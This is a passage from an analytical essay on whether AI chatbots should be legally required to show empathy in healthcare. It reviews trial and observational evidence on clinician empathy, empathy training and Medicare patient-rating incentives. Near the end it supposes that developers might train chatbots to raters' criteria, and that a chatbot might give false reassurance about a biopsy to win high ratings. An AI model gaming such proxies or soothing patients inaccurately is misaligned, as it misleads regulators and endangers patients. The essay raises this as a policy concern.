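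A defender of etiquette could accept all this and say that doctors can learn to follow up on hints without sharing the feelings behind them. A developer could also build a chatbot that asks another question when someone keeps returning to a symptom. Halpern would answer that patients hold back until they sense attunement, which a checklist does not provide. But patients may have less reason to hold back with software. Inzlicht and colleagues cite research in which people were often more willing to disclose personal information to virtual agents than to other people, because they worried less about being judged. So even if Halpern is right about doctors, a chatbot may not need empathy to take a good history.

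### Duties on companies

Paul Thagard objects to Hinton that maternal care in humans depends on a biology that computers lack. If correct, this objection would defeat most capacity requirements. Boran endorses it in a TechCentral.ie column and adds that simulated caring does not guarantee how a machine will behave when its incentives change. Thagard looks to governments instead. In *AI Boom or Doom?* (2026), a draft book on the philosophy and psychology of AI, he aims to give a theory of government regulation and apply it to AI.

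Critics who agree that a maternal AI is implausible disagree about why. *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?*, a Psychology Today article whose writers refer to the argument of Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather as their own, sides with Thagard but argues that the problem is not merely biochemical. It says that care also requires felt reciprocity between emotional beings, and that simulated emotion is often strategic, unlike a mother's care. Engineers trying to meet a capacity requirement might reproduce what the chemistry does in another material, much as Man and Damasio hope to do with homeostasis, but the objection about reciprocity would remain.

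Regulating conduct is attractive because nobody has to settle what a machine feels. Crable imagines a hospital program that moves well-insured patients ahead of sicker ones. A law could require the hospital to order its surgical list by clinical need, record the reasons and compensate patients whom it wrongly delayed. An inspector could check the records. In the biopsy case, the law could require the chatbot's maker to disclose that the chatbot is software, avoid unsafe reassurance and explain how to reach urgent help. Tavory and Pelled propose a broader version of this approach, a duty to care.

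Jonas Kaplan argued for giving machines feelings on the grounds that nobody can write a rule for every case, but the law seldom tries to. In negligence cases, courts judge whether someone took reasonable care, even in situations no legislator foresaw. This works when a court can compensate the harm and there is a company to sue. It would not help if a system escaped human control, as Hinton fears. Regulators would have to act before anyone built or released such a system. Since Hinton also supports stronger regulation, his dispute with Thagard is mostly about whether people could ever rely on a machine's concern for them in addition to the law.

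An expression requirement is a rule about conduct, because it governs what a system writes. A preference for regulating conduct therefore counts only against a capacity requirement. Anyone who also opposes an expression requirement must argue that other duties would protect patients better or that compulsory warmth would do harm.

Some proposed conduct rules would limit the emotions AI models display. Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, asks in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits* for industry self-regulation, national laws and shared norms on how AI models present themselves to users. He wants developers to remove any illusion that their products are conscious. A chatbot built to his standard could not tell the woman that it was suffering with her. It could still say that her news must be frightening, because that describes her feelings, not its own. A legislature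 could combine his limit with a modest expression requirement, but only if the law distinguished between these two kinds of sentence, which a bare demand for "empathy" would not do.

Rules for companies also leave open whether patients should have access to a person. A service with no human staff could meet every duty suggested for the biopsy case by disclosing what it is, giving accurate information and directing emergencies elsewhere. Montemayor and Wagner would still object to using it as a substitute for care.

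### The objections set against the six steps

The entries below are inferences from these writers' stated views, since none of them addresses the six-step argument in this form. "Can accept" means the objection does not depend on denying the step.

| Step | Empathy must come from people | Empathy is partial | Courtesy and competence matter more | Regulate conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Patients of empathic clinicians do better | Accepts | Can accept | Can accept | Can accept |
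| 2. Empathy causes the difference | Accepts | Can accept | Doubts: courtesy and competence may explain it | Can accept |
| 3. An AI system's empathy would cause the same benefit | Denies | Can accept for expressed empathy | Can accept | Can accept for expressed empathy |
| 4. A rule would produce that empathy | Denies: it would produce an imitation | Can accept for expressed empathy | Doubts: the target is unclear | Denies for a capacity requirement |
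| 5. The gains would exceed the costs and beat other rules | Denies: people would come to expect less of human carers | Denies for affective empathy: it distorts decisions | Denies: other standards matter more | Denies: duties on companies would protect patients better |
| 6. The law should require empathy of AI systems | Denies; favours human provision | Denies for affective empathy | Denies; favours courtesy and competence | Denies; favours duties on companies |

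## How much clinicians' empathy improves patients' health

To test whether patients of empathic clinicians do better and whether empathy is the reason, researchers have compared patients whose doctors happen to differ in empathy and have run randomised trials of empathic consultations. The trials are the better place to start because a benefit in a trial supports steps 1 and 2 together.

### Randomised trials

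Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2014), in *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes*, looked for trials in which researchers changed how clinicians dealt with patients and then measured the patients' health. They left out trials that measured only satisfaction or whether patients took their medicine, and trials that gave one group longer consultations. The thirteen trials that qualified measured outcomes including blood pressure, weight, pain and quality of life.

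Kelley and colleagues combined these different outcomes using the standardised mean difference, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The pooled estimate was d = 0.11 (p = .02), and results from single trials ranged from −0.23, where patients in the intervention group did worse, to 0.66. A p value of .02 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.20, so the average effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

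Suppose we pick one patient at random from the empathy arm of a trial and one from the control arm. If outcomes in both arms follow bell curves of the same width, the probability that the patient from the empathy arm does better is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given value. The $\sqrt{2}$ comes in because the gap between two random patients varies more than one patient's outcome does. For d = 0.11 the answer is about 53 per cent, against 50 per cent if empathy did nothing. Put another way, if half of all patients do well after an ordinary consultation, about 54 per cent would do well after an empathic one.

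Kelley and colleagues point out that aspirin's effect on heart attacks over five years is only d = 0.06. This comparison makes empathy's benefit look more impressive than it is, because most people in an aspirin trial never have a heart attack, and d is always small for rare events. A drug that halved a 2 per cent risk would have a d of about 0.08, and few people would call that a minor benefit. On a ten-point pain scale with a standard deviation of two points, d = 0.11 is about a fifth of a point. That may still be worth having if clinicians only need to be kinder to achieve it.

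Most of the thirteen trials were not designed to test the effect of the relationship between patient and clinician, let alone empathy. Six taught communication skills, and three used motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. Eight gave the intervention group something extra that might have improved health by itself, such as leaflets or monthly performance reports for doctors. The other five changed only the relationship, and only one of these tested what Kelley and colleagues classify as empathic care.

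In that trial, three acupuncturists treated 279 people with osteoarthritis. Each was empathic with some patients, but with others tried to be less empathic and to talk as little as possible. If empathy relieves pain, such a sharp contrast should have been a good way to detect the effect. *Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations*, a later review by Howick, Moscrop and colleagues (2018), also includes the trial and reports that patients treated empathically did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

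Howick and his co-authors pooled seven trials of empathic consultations and found a small benefit for pain, anxiety and satisfaction. The standardised mean difference was 0.18, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.32. This means that a randomly chosen patient from the empathy group would do better than one from the comparison group about 55 per cent of the time. *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations* (Smith, Bishop and colleagues, 2020) examines what each of the seven trials involved. The table gives the trials' effect sizes with the signs reversed, so a positive number means patients did better with empathy.

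| Empathic consultation | Compared with | Benefit (SMD) |
|---|---|---|
| Sham acupuncture for irritable bowel syndrome | An acupuncturist who barely spoke | 0.52 |
| Visit to a general practitioner (outcome: satisfaction) | Untrained doctors | 0.35 |
| Visit to a general practitioner for osteoarthritis pain | Untrained doctors | 0.19 |
| Bad news from an oncologist | Untrained oncologists | 0.16 |
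| Interview with nursing staff about their back pain | An interviewer who did not validate what they said | 0.13 |
| Anaesthetist's visit before day surgery | A neutral visit, five minutes shorter | 0.02 |
| Real or sham acupuncture for chronic pain | An unempathic practitioner | −0.16 |

The two largest effects should be considered separately from the rest, because one measures satisfaction rather than health and the other comes from the irritable bowel trial, whose warm arm included much besides empathy. The unweighted average of the remaining five is about 0.07. That isn't a fair estimate of the effect either, since dropping the largest results from any list lowers its average. Still, the evidence that empathy alone improves health is weaker than the pooled 0.18 suggests.

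The same review covered trials in which practitioners encouraged patients to expect treatment to work. This had a larger effect, 0.43, on psychological outcomes, mostly pain, and an effect of 0.18 on physical outcomes such as lung function and length of hospital stay. *The effect of patient practitioner communication on pain* (2016) reports that positive suggestions and information before a procedure seem to reduce pain, but that it is unclear which elements of communication work. A doctor who says "this usually helps" may therefore relieve more pain than one who says "this must be hard for you". If so, when doctors in a trial say both, some of the benefit attributed to empathy will be due to optimism.

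Later reviews have not settled how much clinicians' empathy improves patients' health. In *The effect of practitioner empathy on patient satisfaction*, Keshtkar, Madigan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 14 randomised trials with 80 practitioners and 1,986 patients. All the trials pointed towards greater satisfaction, but they were reported too poorly for a definitive estimate of the increase. The reviewers judged five trials to have a high risk of bias and had some concerns about the other nine. The trials averaged fewer than six practitioners each, so one unusually likeable doctor could noticeably change a result. Greater satisfaction also doesn't necessarily mean better health, because a patient may be satisfied with a doctor who has missed her tumour.

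Ren-Sun's undergraduate thesis, *Impact of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Medical and Psychological Outcomes*, updated Kelley's review with eight reports published between 2012 and 2018 and found an effect of d = 0.165 (p = .004). This seems to confirm the earlier result, although two of the eight reports describe the same Swedish patients at different times. Another trial taught doctors to check which medicines were unsuitable for older people, and any benefit from that is very weak evidence about empathy.

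One experiment, *Possible alleviation of symptoms and side effects through clinicians’ nocebo information*, came closer to testing the words alone. Volunteers watched videos of a consultation and imagined themselves as the patient. When the clinician added reassurance of continuing support, the volunteers felt more satisfied, more trusting and more confident in their own abilities, by around half a standard deviation or more. But they did not expect to cope any better, and they were no less anxious. Volunteers watching a video have less at stake than the woman with the biopsy report, so the finding may not hold for her. But it fits a pattern in the trials, where empathy changes patients' opinions of a consultation more reliably than it changes their health.

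### A warm encounter and a cold one

The irritable bowel trial in the first row of the table is the clearest attempt to separate the effect of a warm encounter from that of the treatment. Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues (2008), in *Components of placebo effect*, randomly assigned 262 adults to three groups. One group stayed on a waiting list. The other two had sham acupuncture twice a week, with needles that retract into the handle instead of piercing the skin. The acupuncturists were businesslike with one group and warm and attentive with the other.

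In the businesslike version, the first meeting lasted less than five minutes. Practitioners said that they had read the patient's questionnaire, knew what to do and had instructions not to converse. They placed the needles and left the room for 20 minutes. In the warm version, practitioners spent 45 minutes with the patient at the first meeting before placing the needles. They asked about symptoms, relationships, way of life and what the patient thought the illness meant. They listened actively, expressed empathy and paused for 20 seconds of thoughtful silence while feeling the pulse. They also talked about their good results with the condition and their confidence in acupuncture.

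After three weeks, 28 per cent of patients on the waiting list reported adequate relief from their symptoms, compared with 44 per cent of those with a businesslike acupuncturist and 62 per cent of those with a warm one. The warm acupuncturist therefore gave relief to about one more patient in every five or six than the businesslike one. On a seven-point scale of overall improvement, the businesslike group averaged 4.3 and the warm group 5.0, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.3. Dividing the difference by 1.35, the average of the two standard deviations, gives the 0.52 in the table. The results were similar at six weeks.

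Both groups had the same fake treatment, so the needles cannot explain the difference between them. But the warm arm combined empathy with 40 more minutes of attention, questions about the patient's life and a confident prediction of success. Kaptchuk and his co-authors say that future research will have to determine how much each element matters. The businesslike arm also differed from ordinary care, because its practitioners said they weren't allowed to talk with patients, which few doctors do. That coldness may have harmed patients and caused some of the gap.

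Warmth may have worked partly through expectation, by maintaining patients' belief in the treatment. At three weeks, 76 per cent of the businesslike group and 84 per cent of the warm group believed they were getting real acupuncture. By six weeks, belief had dropped to 56 per cent in the businesslike group but was still 84 per cent in the warm group. This trial, which Kelley helped to run, was ineligible for Kelley's review because the review excludes trials with consultations of unequal length.

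Patients reported all the outcomes themselves. This is reasonable for irritable bowel syndrome, which has no objective measure of severity, and feeling better is a real benefit. Kaptchuk and colleagues chose the condition because they expected such effects to appear most readily where symptoms are subjective, and they leave open whether the findings apply to illnesses that doctors can measure objectively.

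### Patients of more and less empathic doctors

A blood test, haemoglobin A1c, shows how well people with diabetes have controlled their blood sugar over recent months, so researchers can measure outcomes without relying on patients' reports. Hojat, Louis and colleagues (2011), in *Physicians’ Empathy and Clinical Outcomes for Diabetic Patients*, asked 29 family doctors at one American practice to complete the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, a questionnaire about their own attitudes. They also looked up the latest test results of 891 of the doctors' diabetic patients. Blood sugar was under good control in 56 per cent of patients whose doctors scored in the top third, 49 per cent in the middle third and 40 per cent in the bottom third. Cholesterol control followed the same pattern.

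After adjusting for the age and sex of doctors and patients, and for the patients' insurance, the odds of good control were 1.8 times as high with a top-third doctor as with a bottom-third one. A standard conversion puts this on the same scale as the trials:

$$d = \ln(\text{odds ratio}) \times \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}$$

It gives an effect size (d) of about 0.32, nearly three times the pooled figure from Kelley's trials. But it compares the most and least empathic doctors in the practice, and the gap in empathy between them is probably wider than a few hours of training would produce.

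The main difficulty in reading this result as cause and effect is that a confounder, something that influences both doctors' empathy and patients' outcomes, could link the two even if neither affects the other. Hojat and colleagues did not adjust for the severity of each patient's diabetes, although they note that the practice ignored severity when assigning patients. They also noticed that the more empathic doctors saw fewer patients. The nine top scorers had about 23 patients each in the study, and the ten bottom scorers had about 40. A doctor with a lighter workload has more time to adjust insulin doses and may also find it easier to agree with statements about caring how patients feel.

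The result is also less certain than it would be with 891 independent patients, because empathy varied only between their 29 doctors, and patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. With $m$ patients per doctor and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Here $m$ is about 31. If $\rho$ were 0.05, within the range that Kelley and colleagues report for similar trials, the sample would provide about as much information as 360 independent patients. The difference in blood sugar would probably remain statistically significant after that correction, but by a much smaller margin.

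Del Canale and colleagues, with help from Hojat's group, ran a far larger study in Italy using the same questionnaire. ACP's *Physician empathy associated with outcomes for diabetes patients* (2012) reports that it covered 242 primary care doctors in Parma and 20,961 of their patients, and that patients of highly empathic doctors had fewer acute emergencies such as diabetic coma. These emergencies matter more to patients than a laboratory value does, and the larger number of doctors makes luck a less likely explanation. But the study used past records from a single year, and doctors who are conscientious in general might both score well on empathy and catch dangerous blood sugar levels early. Researchers who also used the Jefferson scale in a large American health system found no link between doctors' empathy and either blood sugar or cholesterol.

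In these diabetes studies, doctors supplied the empathy scores and laboratories or hospitals supplied the outcomes. In many other studies, patients report both. Licciardone and colleagues (2024) used patients' reports in this way when they linked doctors' empathy to pain and disability in people with chronic low back pain. Patients who are cheerful, grateful or inclined to give positive answers may report both a more empathic doctor and a better result.

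*Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations* reports that, in face-to-face consultations, patients whose ratings of their doctor's empathy were in the top third had about 36 times the odds of being satisfied as patients whose ratings were in the bottom third. For enablement, which is how able patients feel to understand and cope with their illness, the odds were about six times as high. Using the conversion above, an odds ratio of 36 corresponds to a d of about 2.0, an effect that hardly any medical treatment achieves. It is more likely that patients' ratings of empathy and satisfaction partly measure the same thing.

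Even if a doctor's empathy has no effect on health, a patient's mood can produce a small correlation between her rating of the doctor and her report of her health. If mood has a correlation of $a$ with the rating and $b$ with the report, and nothing else links the two, their correlation will be $a \times b$. With $a$ and $b$ both at 0.48, the result is 0.23, and mood accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in each answer.

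### Why the observational figures are larger

A correlation of 0.23 is what Lelorain, Gehenne and colleagues (2023), in *The association of physician empathy with cancer patient outcomes*, found when they pooled 55 observational articles covering 12,976 cancer patients. They excluded randomised trials. To compare a correlation with the trial results, we can convert it:

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}$$

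An r of 0.23 converts to a d of about 0.47, more than four times Kelley's figure. With an effect of that size, the patient with the more empathic doctor would do better about 63 per cent of the time. Lelorain and colleagues conclude that empathy is "a real necessity for patient health".

Differences in populations and outcomes may explain part of the gap. People with cancer often face worse news than people with osteoarthritis, and the correlation was higher in consultations about bad news (0.33) than in others (0.20). Kelley's trials also had to measure health, whereas 45 per cent of the outcomes in the cancer studies concerned care, such as patients' satisfaction with it, and only 12 per cent were physical. In two of the seven articles on satisfaction, the questionnaire included items that came very close to measuring empathy.

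But the correlation also depends heavily on how researchers studied empathy, as the conversions in the next table show.

| Evidence | r | d | Chance that the patient with more empathic care does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer studies, all | 0.23 | 0.47 | 63% |
| Cancer studies, empathy and outcome measured at one time | 0.27 | 0.56 | 65% |
| Cancer studies, outcome measured later | 0.07 | 0.14 | 54% |
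| Cancer studies, researchers coded the doctor's empathy | 0.05 | 0.10 | 53% |
| Randomised trials, Howick and colleagues | – | 0.18 | 55% |
| Randomised trials, Kelley and colleagues | – | 0.11 | 53% |

In cancer studies where researchers measured the outcome later, or had someone other than the patient judge the doctor, the results were about the same as in the trials. We would expect this if much of the 0.47 came from mood, shared questionnaires and reverse causation.

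Reverse causation means that the patient's health affects the doctor's empathy or the patient's rating of it. Lelorain and colleagues acknowledge that patients who feel well may see their doctors as kinder. In an earlier study by Lelorain's group, the emotional side of doctors' empathy when giving bad news predicted a higher risk of death for patients. Lelorain and colleagues suggest that too much emotion may convey hopelessness, but doctors may also be gentlest with patients they expect to die. If so, observational studies would make empathy look less helpful than it is.

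The lower figures may be too low for other reasons as well. Lelorain and colleagues note that much can happen to a cancer patient in the three or six months before a follow-up, and that coding systems mostly record how doctors respond to emotions and may miss a sincere interest in the patient. A doctor who sees that a patient wants facts before comfort may score poorly for responding appropriately. The correlation was also no smaller for outcomes that patients did not report themselves, which suggests that shared questionnaires are not the whole explanation.

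The trials may also understate the effect. In Cartwright's equation, a trial measures the average benefit of empathy multiplied by the difference in empathy between the two arms, $x - x'$. If training makes a doctor only slightly more empathic, the trial will find a small effect even if empathy is powerful. Reviews of training give this some support. *Educational and Professional Development Interventions to Strengthen Empathy, Compassion, and Relational Care* found that professionals' reports about themselves improved more consistently than the empathy patients experienced. Someone who believes empathy matters a great deal can reasonably say that most trials have barely tested it. The acupuncture trial with the negative result is harder to explain this way, because its practitioners deliberately made the two versions as different as they could, but it was only one trial with three practitioners.

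*Therapeutic modulation of empathy* cites a review of 455 studies which found that greater empathy is associated with better clinical outcomes and better experiences of care. With so many studies, chance is an unlikely explanation. But if most of them ask the same patients about both the doctor and the outcome, they share a source of error that more observational studies of the same kind won't remove.

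Step 1 therefore holds up reasonably well, at least for pain, distress and how patients experience their care. The evidence for step 2 is weaker. The trials make it likely that changing how clinicians deal with patients does some good on average, probably between 0.1 and 0.2 of a standard deviation, but they do not show that empathy causes the benefit. According to Smith and colleagues, the seven "empathy" trials most often taught clinicians to explain the treatment, which five of them included. Four taught clinicians to express understanding, and four taught them to be friendly. The questionnaires also fail to separate empathy from other qualities. Howick, Morley and Floridi would use the CARE measure to test artificial carers, but Lelorain and colleagues count only two of its ten items as really about empathy, and they accept that their own results may reflect kindness as much as empathy.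 Smajdor, Stöckl and Salter could cite the same trials in favour of courteous doctors who explain things properly.

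## What happened when health systems required empathy of clinicians

Even if empathy improves patients' health, a rule requiring it may not, because the rule may add little empathy or do harm of its own. In the terms of Cartwright's equation, its net benefit is

$$B = \langle b\rangle\,(x_{\text{rule}} - x_{\text{no rule}}) - C$$

where $x$ is how empathic consultations are, $b$ is how much patients gain from that empathy, and $C$ is any harm that the rule does to patients. If the rule leaves consultations as they were, $B$ is zero or negative however large $b$ is. There is some evidence about this from medicine. Professional bodies have written compassion into their codes, researchers have tested empathy training, and the US government has paid hospitals partly according to patients' ratings.

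### What the codes demand

UK doctors work under the General Medical Council's *Good medical practice*, which states: "You must treat patients with kindness, courtesy and respect." Londonwide LMCs' *Good medical practice 2024 summary* says "must" marks a legal or ethical duty that doctors have to meet or be able to justify not meeting.

The standard goes on to explain that kindness involves communicating sensitively, listening, acknowledging concerns, explaining the reasons for advice, and looking out for pain or distress and trying to relieve it. A patient or colleague could observe most of this. A few items call for cognitive empathy, such as recognising that someone may be vulnerable even if they don't seem to be. None requires the doctor to be moved, and the chapter on patients never uses the word "empathy".

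The American Medical Association's *AMA Principles of Medical Ethics* (2001) comes closer to requiring a feeling. It says physicians shall be dedicated to providing competent care "with compassion and respect for human dignity and rights". But its preamble calls the principles "standards of conduct", not laws.

Both codes are therefore poor precedents for a capacity requirement, but better ones for a rule about what a system says and does. The British code includes the useful limit that kindness doesn't mean agreeing to every request or withholding relevant information because it may upset the patient. Under a similar rule, a chatbot would still have to tell the woman with the biopsy report that a carcinoma is a cancer.

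It is hard to tell whether such codes make doctors kinder, because a code that covers every doctor in a country leaves no comparison group. A code may also be useful without changing the average consultation, for instance by giving patients grounds to complain about the worst ones.

### Trials of empathy training

Training is easier to evaluate because researchers can assign it at random. In *Assessing the effect of empathy-enhancing interventions in health education and training*, Winter, Issa and colleagues reviewed 26 randomised trials with about 2,900 students and professionals. The courses lasted from 20 minutes to 42 hours, with an average of about ten hours. In the 22 trials with usable data, training raised measured empathy by 0.52 of a standard deviation (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.67). At that effect size, a randomly chosen trained participant would score higher than an untrained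 one about 64 per cent of the time.

The gain seems to fade. It was 0.69 in follow-ups within 12 weeks but 0.34 in later ones, though only four trials followed participants for at least three months. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* likewise reports that the effects of training often decline without reinforcement. A health system that required one course at medical school would probably get a smaller gain than the headline figure.

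Eighteen of these 26 trials also relied only on participants' ratings of themselves, and the participants often knew that the course was supposed to make them more empathic. Self-ratings improved in 15 of the 22 trials that used them, while ratings by patients, actors or experts improved in four of eight.

*A systematic review identifying effective teaching methods and their combinations* (Ngo, Sokolovic and colleagues, 2025) covered far more trials, 111 with 11,111 doctors and medical students. Its overall effect size was almost the same (d = 0.50), but the effect varied greatly depending on who judged empathy.

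| Who judged the doctor's empathy | Trials | Effect of training (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coders, or a test of ability | 72 | 0.67 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| The person talking to the doctor, such as a patient | 23 | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.34 |
| The doctor | 10 | 0.12 | −0.10 to 0.33 |
| A mixture | 4 | 0.37 | 0.13 to 0.61 |

Patients and others in the conversation noticed a gain a little over a third as large as the one coders recorded. Ngo and colleagues suggest "teaching to the test" as one explanation, because the coders' criteria closely match the content of the courses. For example, if a course teaches doctors to name the patient's emotion aloud and coders count how often they do it, the count will rise even if patients find the habit irritating. The two figures come from different trials, though, so other differences may explain some of the gap. Publication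 bias may also have inflated the overall estimate.

The pattern for self-ratings is less consistent. In *The effectiveness of teaching clinical empathy to medical students*, Fragkos and Crampton pooled 16 trials and found an overall effect of 0.68. Self-ratings improved by 0.83 and more objective measures by 0.69, a difference that chance could explain. Leaving out one Indian trial with an effect of 2.77 lowered the overall estimate to 0.55.

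These trials mostly tested a skill, even when the papers used the word "affective". *Teaching cognitive and affective empathy in medicine*, by Ngo, Sokolovic and Jenkins, defines affective empathy as accurately understanding other people's emotions and responding appropriately. A doctor could get better at this without feeling anything more for her patients.

None of the 16 trials that Fragkos and Crampton pooled measured patient outcomes. Smith and colleagues analysed seven trials that did, and found the small average benefit of 0.18 discussed earlier.

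A large gain in empathy scores might produce only a small gain in health, as a rough calculation shows. In the American diabetes study, the difference in blood sugar control between patients of top-third and bottom-third doctors was equivalent to 0.32 standard deviations. If doctors' empathy scores follow a bell curve, the two groups' averages are about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so each standard deviation of empathy corresponds to about 0.15 standard deviations of health. Raising a doctor's empathy by half a standard deviation would then improve patients' health by about 0.07 standard deviations, even if empathy caused the whole difference. The trials that followed patients found larger gains, but they often changed other things besides empathy.

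A compulsory course might achieve less than courses tested in trials. People in trials have usually agreed to take part, whereas a mandate would also include clinicians who resent attending.

### Paying hospitals for patients' ratings

Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, has gone beyond training and tied money to what patients report. Hospitals send the HCAHPS survey (Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems) to a random sample of adult patients between 48 hours and six weeks after discharge. It asks about communication with doctors and nurses, help from staff, cleanliness, noise and other parts of the stay. Medicare does not publish an empathy score, but the scores for doctor and nurse communication come close.

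*Patient hospital experience improved modestly* (Papanicolas, Figueroa and colleagues, 2017) describes how the payments work. Medicare began publishing each hospital's results in 2008. In 2011 it introduced the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing programme, which rewards hospitals for ranking high on these and other measures or for improving. From 2015, patients' experience made up a quarter of a hospital's performance score, and the score affected 1.75 per cent of its Medicare payments. A hospital that received $100 million from Medicare therefore had about $440,000 at stake on patients' experience, an average of about $55,000 for each of eight measures, including communication with doctors.

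Papanicolas and her co-authors compared 3,033 hospitals in the incentive programme with 419 outside it. Before the programme began, the share of patients who gave their hospital 9 or 10 out of 10 was rising by 1.51 percentage points a year in the participating hospitals and 1.28 in the others. Afterwards, the rise slowed to 0.56 and 0.47 points a year, respectively. It slowed by 0.14 points a year more in the participating hospitals, a difference well within what chance could produce. Even the favourable end of the confidence interval, a gain of 0.30 points a year, would add up to less than one percentage point over the three years studied.

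The incentive also did not speed up improvement in the hospitals that had started with the lowest ratings. Of the other measures, only cleanliness differed significantly, and its improvement slowed more in hospitals with the incentive.

The comparison is imperfect because most of the 419 hospitals were small, mostly rural critical access hospitals, and the other 40 were in Maryland, which had its own quality incentives. But the two groups had similar trends before 2011, and the result held when the researchers matched hospitals of similar size, ownership and location. HealthDay's *Limited Change With Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program* (2017) reports that in another evaluation, Ryan and colleagues also found no improvement in patients' experience compared with control hospitals.

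In these studies, the requirement failed because the payments had little or no effect on hospitals' scores. The studies don't show that hospitals raised their scores while neglecting patients.

### When patients' approval is the target

A stronger incentive might have changed behaviour, but not necessarily for the better. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) covered 51,946 American adults who had rated their care. Four of the five questions were about how often clinicians listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. In the following year, the most satisfied quarter of patients cost 8.8 per cent more to treat than the least satisfied quarter and had 12 per cent higher odds of a hospital admission, although they visited emergency departments slightly less. In the subgroup with mortality data, followed for an average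 of 3.9 years, the most satisfied patients had a 26 per cent higher risk of death (confidence interval 5 to 53 per cent).

One explanation is that doctors please patients by granting requests for tests and drugs that do little good and some harm. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order unnecessary services, such as advanced scans for acute back pain. Another explanation is that sicker people depend more on their doctors and so rate them more highly. The researchers adjusted for health, and the association became stronger when they left out the sickest patients, but people who readily express satisfaction may still differ in ways the survey missed.

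This study is as vulnerable to confounding as the observational studies that favour empathy, and its questions about listening and respect resemble those in some of those studies. Anyone who dismisses the higher death rate as confounded should be equally cautious about correlations between kind doctors and healthy patients. The data predate the payment programme, so they can't show that the programme harmed anyone.

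The worry about pleasing patients led to a change in the programme. One HCAHPS question asked how often hospital staff did "everything they could to help you with your pain". During the opioid epidemic, doctors and hospitals feared that this question rewarded prescribing opioids, which are a quick way to get a good answer. The American Hospital Association's *HHS proposes hospital VBP change* (2016) describes a proposal to stop using the three pain questions to set payments but keep publishing the results. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, adopted the change later that year. It said it wanted to "eliminate any financial pressure clinicians may feel to overprescribe medications", according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *CMS Removes Pain Management Questions from HCAHPS Survey* (2016).

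Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017* quotes CMS as also saying there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect". CMS (2017) then rewrote the questions to ask how staff communicated about pain, and removed those too in its rules for 2019. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the survey caused overprescribing, but better evidence that a payment based on patients' approval is hard to defend once people can see a harmful way to earn it.

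### The defence, and the difference with AI

Defenders of these schemes can point out that patients' experience matters in itself, so patient surveys measure at least part of what the schemes are meant to improve. Papanicolas and colleagues also say that most evidence links good scores to better clinical care, in contrast to Fenton's results. And an incentive of $55,000 per measure is so small that its failure is weak evidence about what a much larger one would do.

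Publishing the scores may have done more to raise them than tying payment to them. Scores rose fastest between 2008 and 2011, when they were public but the payment programme had not begun. By 2014 the gap between the hospitals that began with the highest and lowest scores had shrunk from about 25 percentage points to 15. Some of that narrowing is probably chance, because hospitals tend to do better after an unusually bad year. The improvement may also have had other causes, since there was no comparison group of hospitals with unpublished scores.

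Fenton and his co-authors note that patients may remain satisfied when a doctor refuses a request, provided the doctor addresses the concern behind it. Addressing the concern takes longer than writing a prescription, so a health system that rewards satisfaction without paying for longer appointments encourages doctors to write the prescription.

AI companies may respond more strongly to empathy requirements than hospitals did. A hospital has to change how thousands of people talk to patients to improve its communication score, while a developer can change every conversation by retraining one model. A test score that barely moved in hospitals might therefore rise quickly for chatbots. The results of empathy training are a more useful warning, because there the scores did rise. If a regulator relied on proxy raters, who score replies to patients but aren't the patients themselves, developers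 could train their models on the raters' criteria. The scores might then improve much more than patients' experience.

Asking her to rate the chatbot would avoid that problem but bring back the problem with the pain questions. A chatbot cannot prescribe opioids, but it can tell her that the report is probably nothing to worry about. She might rate it highly for reassuring her, then miss her appointment on Monday because she is no longer worried.

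## Whether the benefit carries over when the speaker is an AI

Step 3 of the argument holds that an AI system's empathy would do patients the same good as a clinician's. People who believe this often point out that chatbots already score higher than doctors for empathy. Those ratings come from people who didn't need the replies themselves, so they don't measure whether the replies help patients.

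### Ratings of written replies

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots' replies with those of doctors, nurses and other health workers. In 13 of them, raters scored a chatbot significantly higher for empathy. In the other two, both about dermatology, the dermatologists scored higher. Across the 13 studies with suitable data, a slightly different set, ChatGPT scored higher by a standardised mean difference of 0.87 (confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). A randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would therefore outscore a randomly chosen human one about 73 per cent of the time.

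This lead is roughly five to eight times the health benefit in the pooled trials of clinicians' empathy, but the two numbers measure different things. In Cartwright's equation, ratings of replies are evidence about $x$, how empathic the exchange was, but not about $b$, how much the patient gains from it. If $b$ is zero for people typing to a chatbot, more empathic replies won't improve their health.

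The ratings are also a rough measure of $x$. All the raters were proxy raters: other patients, clinicians, students or lay people who read the exchange afterwards. Even in the one randomised trial, in which outpatients dealt with either reception nurses or a supervised chatbot, outside raters scored the written transcript. Fourteen of the 15 studies used measures that nobody had validated, most often a single question scored from 1 to 5. (Howick, who co-wrote the review, says in his University of Leicester article that the researchers used validated tools, but the review itself counts only one study that did.)

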